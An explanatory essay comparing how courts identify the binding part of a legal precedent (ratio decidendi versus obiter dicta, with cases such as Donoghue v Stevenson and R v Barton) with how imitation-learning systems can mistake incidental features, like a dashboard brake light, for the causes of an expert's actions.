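# Separating Binding Reasons from Incidental Details: Legal Precedent and Learning Behavior from Examples

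## What a precedent binds and what a demonstration teaches

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a court's decision on a disputed point of law also settles that point for later cases of the same kind, and is called a precedent. Following a precedent is difficult because only part of the judgment binds later courts. The rest includes incidental details of the dispute and often the judge's remarks on situations that were not before the court. Imitation learning poses a similar problem. A program receives recordings of an expert at work, called demonstrations, and has to act well in new situations, but the recordings don't mark which features of a scene the expert was responding to.

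### The parts of a judgment

Most court cases create no precedent because the parties agree about the law and the judge only has to decide whose account of the facts to believe. Precedents come from cases in which the law itself was in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides the typical judgment in such a case into five parts: the facts, the issue (the disputed question of law), the reasoning about that issue, the ruling that settles it, and the result (which side won).

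*Donoghue v. Stevenson* (House of Lords, 1932), a Scottish case about a bottle of ginger beer, has all five. The case report gives these facts. At about ten to nine on the evening of 26 August 1928, May Donoghue and a friend were in the Wellmeadow Café in Paisley. The friend ordered ice cream and ginger beer for Donoghue, and also a pear and ice. The café's owner poured some of the ginger beer over the ice cream, and Donoghue drank some of the mixture. When the friend poured out the rest, a decomposed snail floated out of the bottle. Donoghue suffered shock and a stomach illness. The bottle was dark, opaque glass with a metal cap, and its label named the manufacturer, David Stevenson. Donoghue had bought nothing, so she had no contract to sue on. She sued Stevenson for £500, alleging that he had carelessly let snails get at his bottles.

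Stevenson argued that even if Donoghue's story was true, a manufacturer owed no duty of care to a person with whom he had no contract, unless the goods were dangerous in themselves or he knew of the danger. The courts assumed her story was true in order to decide that issue. The first judge let her claim go ahead. Scotland's appeal court threw it out, following its own 1929 decision in *Mullen v Barr & Co* and a companion case. Lord Macmillan, in *M'Alister or Donoghue v. David Stevenson*, could find only one factual difference between those cases and Donoghue's, which was that the earlier ginger beer had contained a mouse rather than a snail.

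The House of Lords, then the final court of appeal for both countries in such cases, reversed that decision by three votes to two. Lords Buckmaster and Atkin (1932) took opposite sides in *M'Alister (or Donoghue) v Stevenson*, the same case under its fuller title. Buckmaster found almost no support for the claim in the older cases except an 1869 decision on a noxious hairwash, of which he said that "few cases can have lived so dangerously and lived so long". Atkin reasoned that all the situations in which the law already recognized a duty of care must have something in common. He concluded that the common element was the idea that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, by which he meant anyone so closely affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind.

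The majority's ruling was much narrower than that. A manufacturer owes the consumer a duty of reasonable care if he sends out a product for human consumption in a form meant to reach the consumer as it left the factory, with no reasonable chance of anyone examining it on the way, and knows that carelessness may cause injury. Lord Tomlin, who dissented with Buckmaster in *McAlister or Donoghue v. Stevenson*, thought the duty could not logically be limited in this way and would have to extend to every maker or repairer of any article.

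The decision only allowed Donoghue to go back to Scotland and try to prove her story. She never did. Stevenson died in 1932 and the parties settled, according to Scottish Archives for Schools' *Lord Moncrieff's Opinion*, so no court ever found that there had been a snail. The precedent still stood because its authority did not depend on whether the story was true.

### Ratio, obiter, distinguishing and overruling

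For a long time, the accepted view was that a judge should not follow a decision that seemed wrong. Lord Leggatt (2024), in his lecture *Precedent in English Law*, quotes a chief justice of 1672 who held that a judge sworn to apply the law must not repeat another court's mistake, because wronging one person is no reason to wrong a second. The stricter modern doctrine developed in the nineteenth century, along with an orderly system of appeals. Lord Neuberger (2016), in *Willers v Joyce*, gives the usual justification, which is that the law becomes anarchic and unpredictable unless junior courts accept the rulings of senior ones on points of law. In England the Supreme Court therefore binds the Court of Appeal, which binds the High Court, and so on down. American judges speak in similar terms. Law & Crime reported that in August 2025 Justice Neil Gorsuch warned lower courts that they may disagree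 with the Supreme Court's decisions but are "never free to defy them".

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two kinds of authority a court's decision can have. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it give good grounds for thinking it correct. It has practical authority if it helps make the law what it is, so that later courts must apply it whether or not they find it convincing. Common law precedents have practical authority.

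Only one part of the decision has that authority. In the Court of Appeal's *R Youngsam v The Parole Board* (2019), Leggatt explained that the doctrine of precedent presupposes that a past case can yield a general proposition with the force of law in later ones. This proposition is the ratio decidendi, or ratio. Other statements that judges make while giving their reasons are obiter dicta (singular dictum), which may persuade a later court, sometimes strongly, but do not bind it. The Open University's *Ratio decidendi and obiter dicta*, a lesson for beginners, warns that judges rarely point out the ratio of their own decisions, and that the professional reporters who try to identify it sometimes get it wrong.

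When Donoghue's ginger-beer claim reached the Scottish appeal court, Lord Hunter declined to join his colleagues in following *Mullen*, the mouse case. He reasoned that *Mullen* had really been decided on a failure to prove negligence, so what the judges there had said about a careless manufacturer's liability was a remark in passing, and he was free to disagree with it. His colleagues thought otherwise, and Donoghue lost in that court.

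One way a court can avoid an unwelcome precedent is to distinguish it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a trustee wrongfully gives away trust property, and a court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may rule that this recipient keeps it. Formally, the new ruling must retain every factor in the old ratio and add something to it, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts. Those limits leave a determined judge a lot of room. Leggatt recalls Lord Denning dismissing a House of Lords decision about a paint shop as binding only in a case about another such paint shop.

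The alternative is to overrule the precedent, which removes all its authority. A lower court cannot overrule a higher court's decision, even when it is right that the decision was mistaken. Neuberger describes a 2005 case in which a trial judge declined to follow two Court of Appeal decisions. The House of Lords agreed with the judge about the law and overruled both decisions, but most of the Law Lords said the judge should still have followed them.

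### The car and its brake light

A demonstration has theoretical authority at most. It is worth copying because the expert probably knew what to do, and the learner's task is to work out what the expert based their actions on. The simplest method, behavioral cloning, is to record what the expert observed and did at each moment and train a model to predict the action from the observation. For a car, the observation might be a camera image and the action a movement of the wheel or pedals. The training data are pairs of an observation $X^t$ and an action $A^t$ at each time $t$, and the model is a function $\pi$, called a policy, that maps observations to actions. After training, the policy controls the car.

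De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate how this can go wrong. Two models learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A sees the windshield and the dashboard; for model B, someone has masked the dashboard out. Both predict the driver's actions accurately on the recordings, but on the road B drives well and A does not. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when the light is on. It has mistaken an effect of braking for the cause. (The car is a thought experiment; the paper's own trials used video games and simulated control tasks.)

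Training never catches the mistake because the rule is almost always right on the recorded data. Suppose, for illustration, that a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes twice for 50 frames each time, and the light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then wrong on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, which makes four errors and an accuracy of 99.6 percent. Two of those errors fall on the frames where a stop has to begin, and they are the only ones that matter when the rule controls the car. If a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because the car is not braking, so the rule does not brake and the light stays off.

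The brake light here is an incidental feature, meaning that it accompanies the action but is not a reason for it. A rule based on such a feature is a shortcut, because it fits the training examples but fails elsewhere. The shortcut is exposed by distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. Imitation learning itself produces this shift, because the expert's actions determined what the camera saw next in the recordings, while the policy's own actions determine it on the road. More recordings of the same kind of driving may not help, because the light also comes on in those when the driver presses the pedal.

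An intervention can separate a feature that causes the expert's action from one that only accompanies it. Someone sets one feature by hand, holds the rest fixed, and sees whether the action changes. The expert drives on if the brake light is switched on while the road is clear, and still brakes if the light is switched off while a pedestrian is crossing. De Haan and colleagues want to know $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$, the probability of each action when someone has set the observation to a given value. Ordinary cloning estimates the probability of each action when that value occurred without intervention, and for the brake light the two probabilities are very different.

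### Counting the possibilities

We can roughly quantify the difficulty that the judge and the machine share. Consider ten facts from *Donoghue*: the drink was ginger beer, the maker meant it for the public, the glass was opaque, the maker had sealed the bottle, a friend had bought it, the contaminant was a snail, the drink went over ice cream, the friend also ordered a pear and ice, the café was in Paisley, and it was evening. Suppose the decision rests on some set of these facts, so that an injured consumer wins if every fact in the set is present and loses otherwise. Each fact is either in the set or out of it, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets. All ten facts were present and Donoghue won, so her case alone rules out none of them. It fits the hypothesis that the opaque glass and sealed bottle were what counted just as well as the hypothesis that the evening and the Paisley location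 were.

Suppose a second case involves a mouse instead of a snail, at noon, in Edinburgh, with no pear, so that four of the ten facts are missing. If the consumer wins again, only sets drawn from the other six facts can be right. There are $2^6 = 64$ of these, so the decision rules out 960 candidates. If the consumer loses, at least one of the four missing facts must have mattered, but the decision does not show which. It rules out only those 64 sets, and 960 candidates remain.

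A case that differs from the original in a single fact cuts the number of candidate sets to 512, however it is decided, and ten such cases, one for each fact, would leave exactly one set. An engineer with a cooperative expert can produce these cases by intervention, for example by changing only the brake light, while a court has to wait for whatever disputes people bring to it. But the engineer's list of features is usually longer than the court's list of facts. De Haan and colleagues count the candidates in the same way, with each of $n$ features either a cause of the expert's action or not, and 30 features give more than a billion candidates.

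The arithmetic works only if someone has already listed the facts, and that list could as easily include "snail" as "foreign body". Both courts must also have applied the same rule correctly. If *Mullen* is counted as a second sound decision, with Macmillan's single factual difference, the method implies that the snail was essential, so consumers can recover for snails but not for mice. No lawyer would read the two cases that way, and none has to, because the House of Lords rejected the reasoning in *Mullen* that denied a duty. But lawyers need knowledge that the count doesn't provide to decide which cases to trust and which differences to ignore.

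Lawyers have mostly tried to narrow the field in other ways. Leggatt sees a basic divide between prioritizing what judges say and prioritizing what they do, and calls these "precedent as edict" and "precedent as example", labels borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A demonstration is an example, though it can come with an explanation.

There are four main answers to what binds in a precedent. The first is that a decision binds only on what was necessary to reach its result. The second is that the binding part is the facts the court treated as material, together with the outcome. The third is that the court's stated reasons bind. The fourth is that later decisions settle what an earlier one bound, so its ratio is not fixed on the day of judgment. The following sections set out each answer in its strongest form, then test all four against experiments on imitation learning, language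 models and judges.

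## The view that only what was necessary to the result binds

The oldest of the four answers is that a court binds later courts only on what it had to decide. It goes back at least to *Bole v Horton* (1672), in which Sir John Vaughan, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, refused to repeat another court's mistake. The dispute was about inherited land, and some earlier opinions went against Vaughan's view. He dismissed one of them because the judges had been discussing a hypothetical case. His general rule, which Leggatt quotes in his lecture, was that an opinion is "no judicial opinion, nor more than a gratis dictum", meaning a gratuitous remark, if the court could just as well have given the same judgment while holding the contrary opinion. An opinion that did lead to the judgment was judicial even if it was wrong, because the judge had given it on oath and after deliberation.

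Vaughan was sorting opinions by how seriously to take them, and he did not think that even a judicial opinion bound other courts. Once nineteenth-century courts began to treat precedents as strictly binding, lawyers needed to know exactly which propositions were binding, and his distinction became the way to identify them.

Eugene Wambaugh, a Harvard law professor, turned the idea into a procedure in *The Study of Cases* (1894). A lawyer takes the proposition of law for which a case is being cited, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could have reached the same result if it had believed the reversed proposition. If it could not, the case is a precedent for the original proposition; otherwise it is not, however sound the proposition may be. Lücke (1989), in *Ratio Decidendi*, places the test within what he calls the classical theory, under which a lawyer finds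 a rule stated in the judgment, checks that the decision rested on it, and then applies it to later cases much as one would apply a statute. Wambaugh's test is a way to carry out the second step. It resembles switching the brake light by hand to see whether the driver reacts, except that the lawyer only imagines the reversal.

### Reversing the propositions in Donoghue

The majority's narrow ruling was that a manufacturer owes the consumer a duty of care. If the House of Lords had ruled that the manufacturer owes no such duty, Donoghue's claim would have failed even if every word of her story was true, because she had no contract with Stevenson and nobody thought ginger beer dangerous in itself. The Lords could not then have allowed her appeal, so the ruling was necessary to the result.

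If one of the Law Lords had remarked that the café owner was not to blame, since he couldn't see into the bottle either, that remark would be a dictum. Stevenson would have owed the same duty even if the café owner had been to blame.

Atkin's neighbour principle is harder to test because it can be reversed in two ways. If we reverse it to say that people never have to take care not to injure their neighbours, Donoghue loses, since she was Stevenson's neighbour in Atkin's sense. The principle then passes the test, and the case binds later courts to a very wide rule. If we reverse it to say only that people do not *always* have to take such care, the Lords could still have found for her on the narrower rule about manufacturers, and the principle is a dictum.

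The milder reversal also eliminates the manufacturer's rule, though it looks more sensible. If manufacturers did not always owe consumers a duty, the Lords could still have found for Donoghue on a rule about drinks, or about ginger beer in opaque bottles, so the broader rule was not necessary to the result. The same test eliminates each narrower rule in turn, until all that remains is that a consumer wins on exactly these facts.

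American courts have run into the same difficulty. In *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, Tyler finds that the US Supreme Court has recently given "necessary" four different meanings. In some cases, the holding (the American term for the binding part) is only that the outcome follows from the facts. In others, it is the main rationale for the outcome, any proposition in the reasoning that led to the outcome, or anything without which the outcome would have been different. Wambaugh's test uses the last of these meanings, but how much it treats as binding depends on a choice of wording that the test doesn't settle.

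### Why limit a court's authority to what it needed?

Coale (2024) gives two reasons for the limit, accuracy and legitimacy. On accuracy, he quotes Chief Justice John Marshall, who explained in *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821) that a court carefully investigates the question before it. The court considers other principles only as they relate to that case, and their bearing on all other cases "is seldom completely investigated". Much of the care comes from the parties, because someone who will lose if the court adopts a proposition has a strong reason to look for flaws in it. Nobody has that reason when the proposition would not affect the result.

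A line of English prison cases gives some support to Marshall's point. In *West* (2005), the House of Lords ruled in favour of prisoners who had been released on licence, that is, on conditions, and then recalled. It relied mainly on the common law, but also accepted that the prisoners had rights under article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles detainees to a speedy court decision on whether their detention is lawful. Lord Bingham's opinion gave nine paragraphs to the common law and one to article 5(4). Nine years later, in *Whiston*, Lord Neuberger and a majority of the Supreme Court concluded that the Convention point was wrong. As the Court of Appeal later recounted, Neuberger complained that four of the five judges in *West* seemed simply to have assumed the point, and that only one had tried to explain why they were not following the European court's decisions.

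The argument from legitimacy is that judges make law only because they have a dispute to resolve, unlike legislators, who may make rules about whatever they like. Leval (2006), in *Judging Under the Constitution*, argues that an American court exceeds its constitutional power when it presents a dictum as binding law. He thinks a later court that accepts the dictum as binding is also at fault, because it has a duty to consider and decide the question itself. Leval, a federal judge, does not object to dicta that clarify a complicated subject or offer guidance, as long as courts do not treat them as law.

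Together, these arguments make a strong case. The court probably gave a necessary ruling its full attention, and it had to make that ruling to do its job. Neither is true of a judge's views on some other dispute that may never arise.

### Two sufficient grounds

The test fails when a court gives two reasons that are each sufficient for the result. Suppose the judges in *Mullen*, the mouse case, had ruled both that a manufacturer owed the consumer no duty and that a mouse in a bottle was not in itself proof of carelessness. If either ruling were reversed, the consumers would still lose because of the other. Neither ruling was therefore necessary, so under the test the decision has no ratio, even though it would have had one if the court had given only one of the reasons.

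Reversing both rulings together does change the result, so strictly, the court needed at least one of them to be right. This doesn't help a later court that has to decide only the question of duty.

Judges have refused to accept this consequence. In *Jacobs v London County Council* (1950), Lord Simonds saw no justification for treating a judge's reason as obiter just because the judge had also given another. He pointed out that if the test were whether the decision would have been the same without that reason, a case that on its face decided two things "would decide nothing". California's courts have mostly agreed, according to the Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise*. They reason that both grounds must have authority because they cannot both lack it.

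This reply is surely right about how courts behave, but it gives up the idea that a ruling binds because it was necessary to the result. *Defining Dicta* (Stearns and Abramowicz, 2005) gives up that idea openly. It defines a holding as the propositions along the court's "chosen decisional path or paths" that the court actually decided, that rest on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment. Both grounds in the imagined *Mullen* qualify, because the judges used both. The drawback is that an extra ground binds even if the court gave it little thought, which is a real worry after *West*.

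A different problem arises when a court makes an important ruling in favour of the side that goes on to lose. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), all five Law Lords agreed that a person could be liable for a careless statement even without a contract. The claimant still lost, because the defendant had disclaimed responsibility for what it said. The claimant would also have lost if the Law Lords had ruled the other way on liability, so on this view that ruling is a dictum. When someone made this argument three years later, Cairns J called it unrealistic. Five Law Lords had examined the authorities closely and said that this kind of claim existed, and he thought a trial judge should proceed on that basis.

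Some American courts use a different rule to deal with such cases. Under what Tyler calls the adjudicative model, a holding is any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case, whether or not the result depended on it. The state courts of Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit use this model. Tyler's example is *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), which concerned the president's power to appoint officials while the Senate is in recess. The Supreme Court ruled that the president could do so during a break within a session, and could fill posts that were already vacant when the break began. It then ruled that a three-day break was too short. The two rulings in the president's favour did not affect the outcome, so they are dicta under the necessity test but holdings under the adjudicative model.

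Tyler found that the Ninth Circuit became more likely to follow its own precedents in disputes about holding and dictum after it adopted the model. But the clearer rule also gives judges an incentive to settle issues they could have left alone, and the necessity test was meant to remove that incentive.

### The "necessary step" and Youngsam

The standard English formula is less strict than Wambaugh's test. It comes from a textbook by Rupert Cross, which Jim Harris later revised, and it defines the ratio as a legal ruling that the judge, openly or by implication, treated as "a necessary step" towards the conclusion. Because the formula depends on what the judge treated as necessary, a lawyer using it looks at the judge's own reasoning and doesn't have to show that no other reasoning would have led to the same conclusion. Samek discussed a similar formula in *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial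 Process and the Ratio Decidendi* in 1964. He thought that "necessary" excluded only what was clearly irrelevant, so judges could lay down very wide rules as long as they tied them to the issues the parties had raised.

*Youngsam* tested how wide such a rule could be. Youngsam, who was serving a fixed sentence, left prison on licence once the law entitled him to. After the authorities recalled him, he complained under article 5(4) that the Parole Board had taken too long to consider his case. The obstacle was *Whiston*, where the majority had ruled that article 5(4) does not apply to recall at any point in a fixed sentence, because the court that passed the sentence has already decided that the whole term is lawful. But Whiston had left prison earlier in his sentence than Youngsam, under a discretionary curfew scheme. Lady Hale agreed that Whiston should lose but would have confined the ruling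 to prisoners like him, and she described the rest as "strictly speaking, obiter dicta".

By Wambaugh's test she was right. If article 5(4) did protect prisoners recalled after release as of right, Whiston would still have lost, because he was not one of them. Youngsam's lawyer argued that the wide ruling was therefore a dictum, which could not displace *West*, so *West* still bound the lower courts. The trial judge accepted that the ruling was a dictum but followed it anyway. The Court of Appeal also ruled against Youngsam, but on the ground that the wide ruling was the ratio.

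Leggatt, one of the three judges, concluded that "necessary" cannot mean logically or causally necessary. Cases decided on two grounds already ruled out a test of whether the result would have been different without the ruling. Even when a judge gives only one ground, there is usually no reason to think the judge would have decided the other way if the ruling had to be slightly broader or narrower. In Leggatt's view, a ruling is necessary if it is part of the best or preferred justification for the result, so that a different rule would leave the result with a weaker justification or none.

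He also thought that Cross and Harris gave too much weight to what the first judge intended, since later courts sometimes properly read a ruling more narrowly than that judge wrote it. In his view, no simple rule or algorithm could identify the ratio. For cases where it is arguable whether a later court may look behind a stated ruling, he listed ten considerations, including how far the judges agreed, how clear the ruling was, whether the parties had argued the point, and whether later courts had approved it. The sixth was a version of Wambaugh's question, asking whether the court would, or sensibly could, have reached the same result without ruling as it did.

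Leggatt's account fits the cases better than the strict test does, but it makes the ratio depend on a judgment about which justification is best, and lawyers can disagree about that indefinitely. His colleague Lady Justice Nicola Davies found the Cross and Harris formula enough to decide the appeal without his account. Lord Justice Haddon-Cave agreed with her and said the court did not need to add further obiter dicta on the meaning of ratio decidendi.

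### Following a dictum on dishonesty

Leggatt still held the traditional view that only the ratio binds. He warned that the doctrine of precedent would fall into disorder if courts, even the Supreme Court, could overrule binding decisions in obiter dicta. The following year, a differently composed Court of Appeal accepted that the Supreme Court had very nearly done so.

Since *R v Ghosh* (1982), juries in criminal cases had applied a two-part test of dishonesty. The defendant's conduct had to be dishonest by the standards of ordinary people, and the defendant had to have realized that it was. In *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), a gambler's civil claim against a casino, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the second part and said that judges should stop directing juries to apply *Ghosh*. Askey explains in *Stare decisis modified* that a civil case could not decide a point of criminal law,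 so the statement was strictly obiter. Wambaugh's test gives the same answer, because the gambler's claim could have come out the same way even if the Court had thought *Ghosh* sound for criminal trials.

A judge at Liverpool Crown Court nevertheless directed a jury according to *Ivey*, and the defendants appealed. In *R v Barton and Booth* (2020), five judges of the Court of Appeal followed the Supreme Court's statement in *Ivey*, although it had been unnecessary to the result there, instead of their own court's binding decision in *Ghosh*. They drew on *R v James* (2006), in which the Court of Appeal had followed the Privy Council, a separate court staffed largely by the same senior judges, rather than the House of Lords. One reason given in *James* was that the House of Lords would clearly have reached the same decision as the Privy Council. The exception in *Barton* applies only when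 a majority of the Supreme Court directs that an otherwise binding Court of Appeal decision should no longer be followed, and sets out an alternative test that it says courts must adopt. The Court of Appeal must then follow that direction "even though it is strictly obiter".

Askey regards this as a minor and logical modification of the doctrine. It is narrow, but it means that a statement can bind an English court without being necessary to the result, at least in the ordinary sense of "necessary". In *Youngsam*, the judges could keep the rule that only the ratio binds by finding that the wide ruling was part of the ratio. In *Barton*, the judges conceded that the statement was unnecessary but held that it bound them anyway.

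Other courts had already moved in this direction. Askey notes that Australia's High Court held in 2007 that its majority's "seriously considered dicta" bind all lower courts. In *Dicta, Schmicta*, Klein and Devins (2013) studied how lower courts in the United States use the distinction between holdings and dicta. They concluded that although lawyers often invoke the distinction in their briefs, they have little reason to expect a lower court ever to use it to rule against a higher court's dicta.

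*Barton* is easier to reconcile with Marshall's argument for the test than with Leval's. Marshall worried that courts seldom investigate what they don't have to decide, but the Supreme Court in *Ivey* had thoroughly reviewed the civil and criminal law of dishonesty, which largely answers that worry. But Leval objects to judges making binding law on a question that their case did not require them to answer, however carefully they considered it.

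## The view that the material facts and the outcome bind

In *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (1930), the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart argued that a precedent consists of the facts the judge treated as material, together with the decision based on them. On this view, a court bound by the precedent has to reach the same outcome if those facts occur again. Goodhart thought lawyers were wrong to search judgments for a binding statement of law, even one necessary to the result.

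Goodhart rejected the judge's stated rule partly because later courts often rewrite it. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines four reasons for rejecting the stated rule. The opinion may contain no rule, the rule may be too wide or too narrow, and appeal judges who agree on the result may give unrelated rules. Lücke traces Goodhart's position to the old maxim that general statements in a judgment are qualified by the facts of the case. If the facts can limit a judge's rule, they seem to have more authority than the rule.

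Goodhart also denied that the judge's reasoning binds, and he thought "ratio decidendi", which means "the reason for deciding", was a misleading name for what does. One of his examples was *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), in which a butcher's servant was hurt when an overloaded van broke down. The court ruled for the butcher, partly because it feared absurd consequences if masters were liable and partly because it thought liability would make servants careless. Goodhart found both reasons unconvincing, but the case still founded the doctrine that an employer was not liable to one worker for another's carelessness. Parliament abolished the doctrine in 1948.

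Courts sometimes decide cases without giving reasons. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer had agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name had sailed, one in October and one in December, and the buyer said he had meant the first. He refused the cotton from the second, and the seller sued. The whole judgment was one sentence in the buyer's favour. Lücke points out that if a case's ratio is the judge's rule, this case has none, yet generations of lawyers have argued about its effect as a precedent.

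Goodhart's best argument is that later courts treat decisions without stated reasons as authority, even though they can follow only the facts and the outcome. A machine that learns from demonstrations is usually in much the same position.

### Finding the material facts

Goodhart's method starts from the facts as the judge stated them. A lawyer may not use the court record to contradict them, because what matters is what the judge took to be true. The lawyer then discards every fact of person, time, place, kind and amount, unless the judge said it was material. The lawyer also discards any other fact that the judge called immaterial or treated as immaterial. If the opinion leaves out a fact that is in the record, the lawyer presumes the judge thought it immaterial, unless there is evidence of an oversight.

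Facts that the judge called material count as material. If the opinion does not distinguish material facts from immaterial ones, all the remaining facts in it count as material. If there is no opinion, all the remaining facts in the record do. When several judges agree on the result but rely on different facts, the precedent covers only cases that have all of those facts. A conclusion based on facts that the judge never found or accepted is a dictum.

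*Rylands v Fletcher* (House of Lords, 1868) was one of Goodhart's examples. Rylands, a mill owner, had contractors build a reservoir on his land. They carelessly failed to block some disused mine shafts under it, and the water escaped and flooded Fletcher's mine. A lawyer presumes that the names of the parties, the location in Lancashire and the amount of water are immaterial. The remaining facts are that Rylands had a reservoir built, the contractors were careless, and water escaped and did damage. The judges held Rylands liable for the damage without relying on the contractors' carelessness, so that fact is immaterial too. The precedent is therefore that a person who has a reservoir built must pay for the damage if the water escapes, even if nobody was careless.

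If the judges had treated the carelessness as material, the case would have decided only that a landowner is liable for the carelessness of contractors. Lücke quotes Goodhart's conclusion that a judge makes law "by his choice of the material facts." A judge who treats a fact as immaterial widens the precedent. If the facts are listed as yes-or-no conditions, each one removed doubles the number of situations the precedent covers.

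The presumptions supply some of the knowledge we lacked when we counted the possible readings of *Donoghue*. Ginger beer and the snail are facts of kind, Paisley is a fact of place, and the evening is a fact of time. Striking out those four leaves six facts and cuts the possible sets from 1,024 to 64 without needing a second case. The majority ignored the ice cream and the pear in its ruling, so we can strike those out too.

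But the presumptions are only rules of thumb about what usually matters in lawsuits, and they can be wrong. In *Raffles* the two sailing dates are facts of time, and the court did not say they were material, so they are presumed immaterial. We can ignore the particular months, but probably not the gap between them, since a buyer has little reason to care which of two ships brings his cotton if both arrive together. Goodhart's list also would not have helped a learner rule out the brake light, which is not a fact of person, time, place, kind or amount.

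### The objections of Montrose and Simpson

In the late 1950s Goodhart's theory set off a debate in the *Modern Law Review*. J. L. Montrose objected that "the facts of the case" could mean either the particular events, such as one dead snail in one bottle in 1928, or a class of events, such as harmful things in drinks. A rule has to refer to classes, and the same event belongs to many of them. In Lücke's account, Montrose suggested that the contaminated ginger beer could count as a harmful drink, a harmful thing for human consumption, a harmful thing for personal use, or a thing capable of any kind of harm.

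These descriptions make very different precedents. *Donoghue* doesn't help someone who gets a rash from a badly made shirt if the material fact is a harmful drink, but it does help if the fact is a harmful thing for personal use. Under Goodhart's presumption about kind, the reader should ignore the fact that the contaminant was a snail, but the presumption doesn't specify what to put in its place. The philosopher Julius Stone developed this point about levels of generality into a much broader attack on the idea of a single ratio. Goodhart replied to Montrose in 1959 but, according to Lücke, ignored the objection.

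A. W. B. Simpson's objection concerns how we know which facts are material. He held that a rule of law always consists of a set of facts and the legal result that ought to follow whenever those facts occur together. On that definition, Goodhart's material facts are the first part of a rule, and a lawyer probably could not pick them out without already having some idea of the whole rule. We know that the contractors' carelessness was immaterial in *Rylands* because the judges explained the liability in a way that left it out. Goodhart's method therefore seems to depend on the statements of law that he refused to treat as binding. Samek notes that Simpson preferred to start from the rule that the judge laid down, openly or by implication.

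Montrose also complained that lawyers use "ratio decidendi" both for the rule a judge put forward and for the rule that binds later courts. He thought the second use encouraged them to assume that every case must contain a binding rule. In a passage that Samek quotes, Montrose credited Goodhart with a similar warning, that lawyers should not let the name determine in advance how they find the rule. But Goodhart assumed that there was a principle to find, even in a case like *Raffles*. Lawyers kept arguing about *Raffles*, which shows that they gave it some authority, but not that they found a principle in it. Their failure to agree suggests that the facts and the outcome didn't supply one.

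Goodhart had a partial answer to Simpson. A judge can show which facts matter without stating a rule, for instance by dismissing one of them as irrelevant, much as a person can mark the relevant features of a scene for a robot. But many judges don't do this, and they also mention facts just to make the story intelligible. Lücke gives the example of an account of a road accident that begins by saying the defendant had set out to visit his uncle. If the judge never indicates which facts matter, Goodhart's fallback rule makes the visit material unless a lawyer can infer that the judge thought otherwise, and the lawyer has to infer this from some idea of the law's purpose.

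### Lücke's repair

Lücke thinks Goodhart's theory is the best explanation of precedent, but only if "facts" and "material" are read more carefully. By "facts" he means the actual facts of the earlier case, as the judge found them, with little removed except their date. A later court compares the two cases without turning those facts into a rule, and asks whether the new facts support the same outcome at least as strongly. If they do, and the earlier decision came from a higher court in the same system, the later court is bound.

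Lücke's main example is *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925), which Goodhart had also used. The defendant's carelessness caused a road accident that put a woman's child in danger, and the woman died of shock. Her husband recovered damages. A later claim concerning an unrelated bystander would be weaker, so *Hambrook* would not strictly bind the court. But if a court had allowed a bystander's claim first, a lower court would have to allow a mother's claim. It could not distinguish the precedent on the ground that she was a mother, because that difference makes her claim stronger.

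Lücke uses "material" to mean important in justifying the decision, so a fact can be material even if the best general rule would leave it out. In *Barwick v English Joint Stock Bank* (1867), a bank's employee committed a fraud for the bank's benefit, and Mr Justice Willes included that benefit in his statement of when an employer is liable. In 1912 the House of Lords held an employer liable for a fraud that an employee had committed for himself, and criticized Willes for stating the rule too narrowly. Lücke defends Willes because the benefit to the bank strengthened the case for holding it liable. In his view, a judge's statement of law strictly binds later courts only in cases that the strongest justification for the decision covers, and those courts decide whether weaker cases deserve the same treatment.

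Lücke's view denies judges a power that Goodhart gave them. Goodhart thought the court in *Hambrook* could have declared the family relationship immaterial and so bound later courts in cases about bystanders. Lücke thinks that would be legislation. In his view, the relationship helped to justify the award, so it remains part of the precedent whatever the judges say about it. Nor does he treat the neighbour principle in *Donoghue* as binding, though he admires it and thinks such broad principles help judges see which cases are alike.

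The repair answers much of Montrose's objection. A court with two cases in front of it has to decide only whether a mouse in a bottle is as good a reason for liability as a snail. It still needs a general description to do that, such as "something that makes the drink harmful", but the description has to cover only those two cases, not every future one. The repair also addresses Stone's complaint, reported by Samek, that a precedent would bind almost no later cases if the facts had to match in every respect, because on Lücke's account a precedent covers stronger cases as well as identical ones.

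Lücke's test does less to answer Simpson's objection. To say that one case is stronger than another, a court has to know which facts support the outcome and how much they count, and the facts alone don't show that. Some pairs of cases cannot be ranked. Suppose an aunt who saw the child killed sues after *Hambrook*. Her relationship to the child makes her claim weaker than the mother's, but what she saw makes it stronger, so Lücke's test does not settle whether *Hambrook* binds the court. A judge's reasons may help with the ranking, but later courts have to supply it themselves if the judge gave none, which is where Goodhart's theory was supposed to have the advantage.

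### The emergency orders of 2025

American courts have faced this problem repeatedly since early 2025. When a lower court blocks a government policy, the government can ask the Supreme Court for a stay, which suspends the lower court's order while the litigation continues. The Court usually decides these requests quickly, with short written arguments and no hearing. *Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy* counts eighteen interim orders about the presidency in the first seven months of Donald Trump's second term, and finds that the executive branch won the vast majority. Such orders usually contain little reasoning but can still have a broad effect as precedents in the lower courts. The requests have continued, and Greene (2026) reported in October, in *How Trump Has Benefited From the Supreme Court's 'Shadow Docket'*, that Trump has made significantly more of them than any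 other recent president and that most have succeeded.

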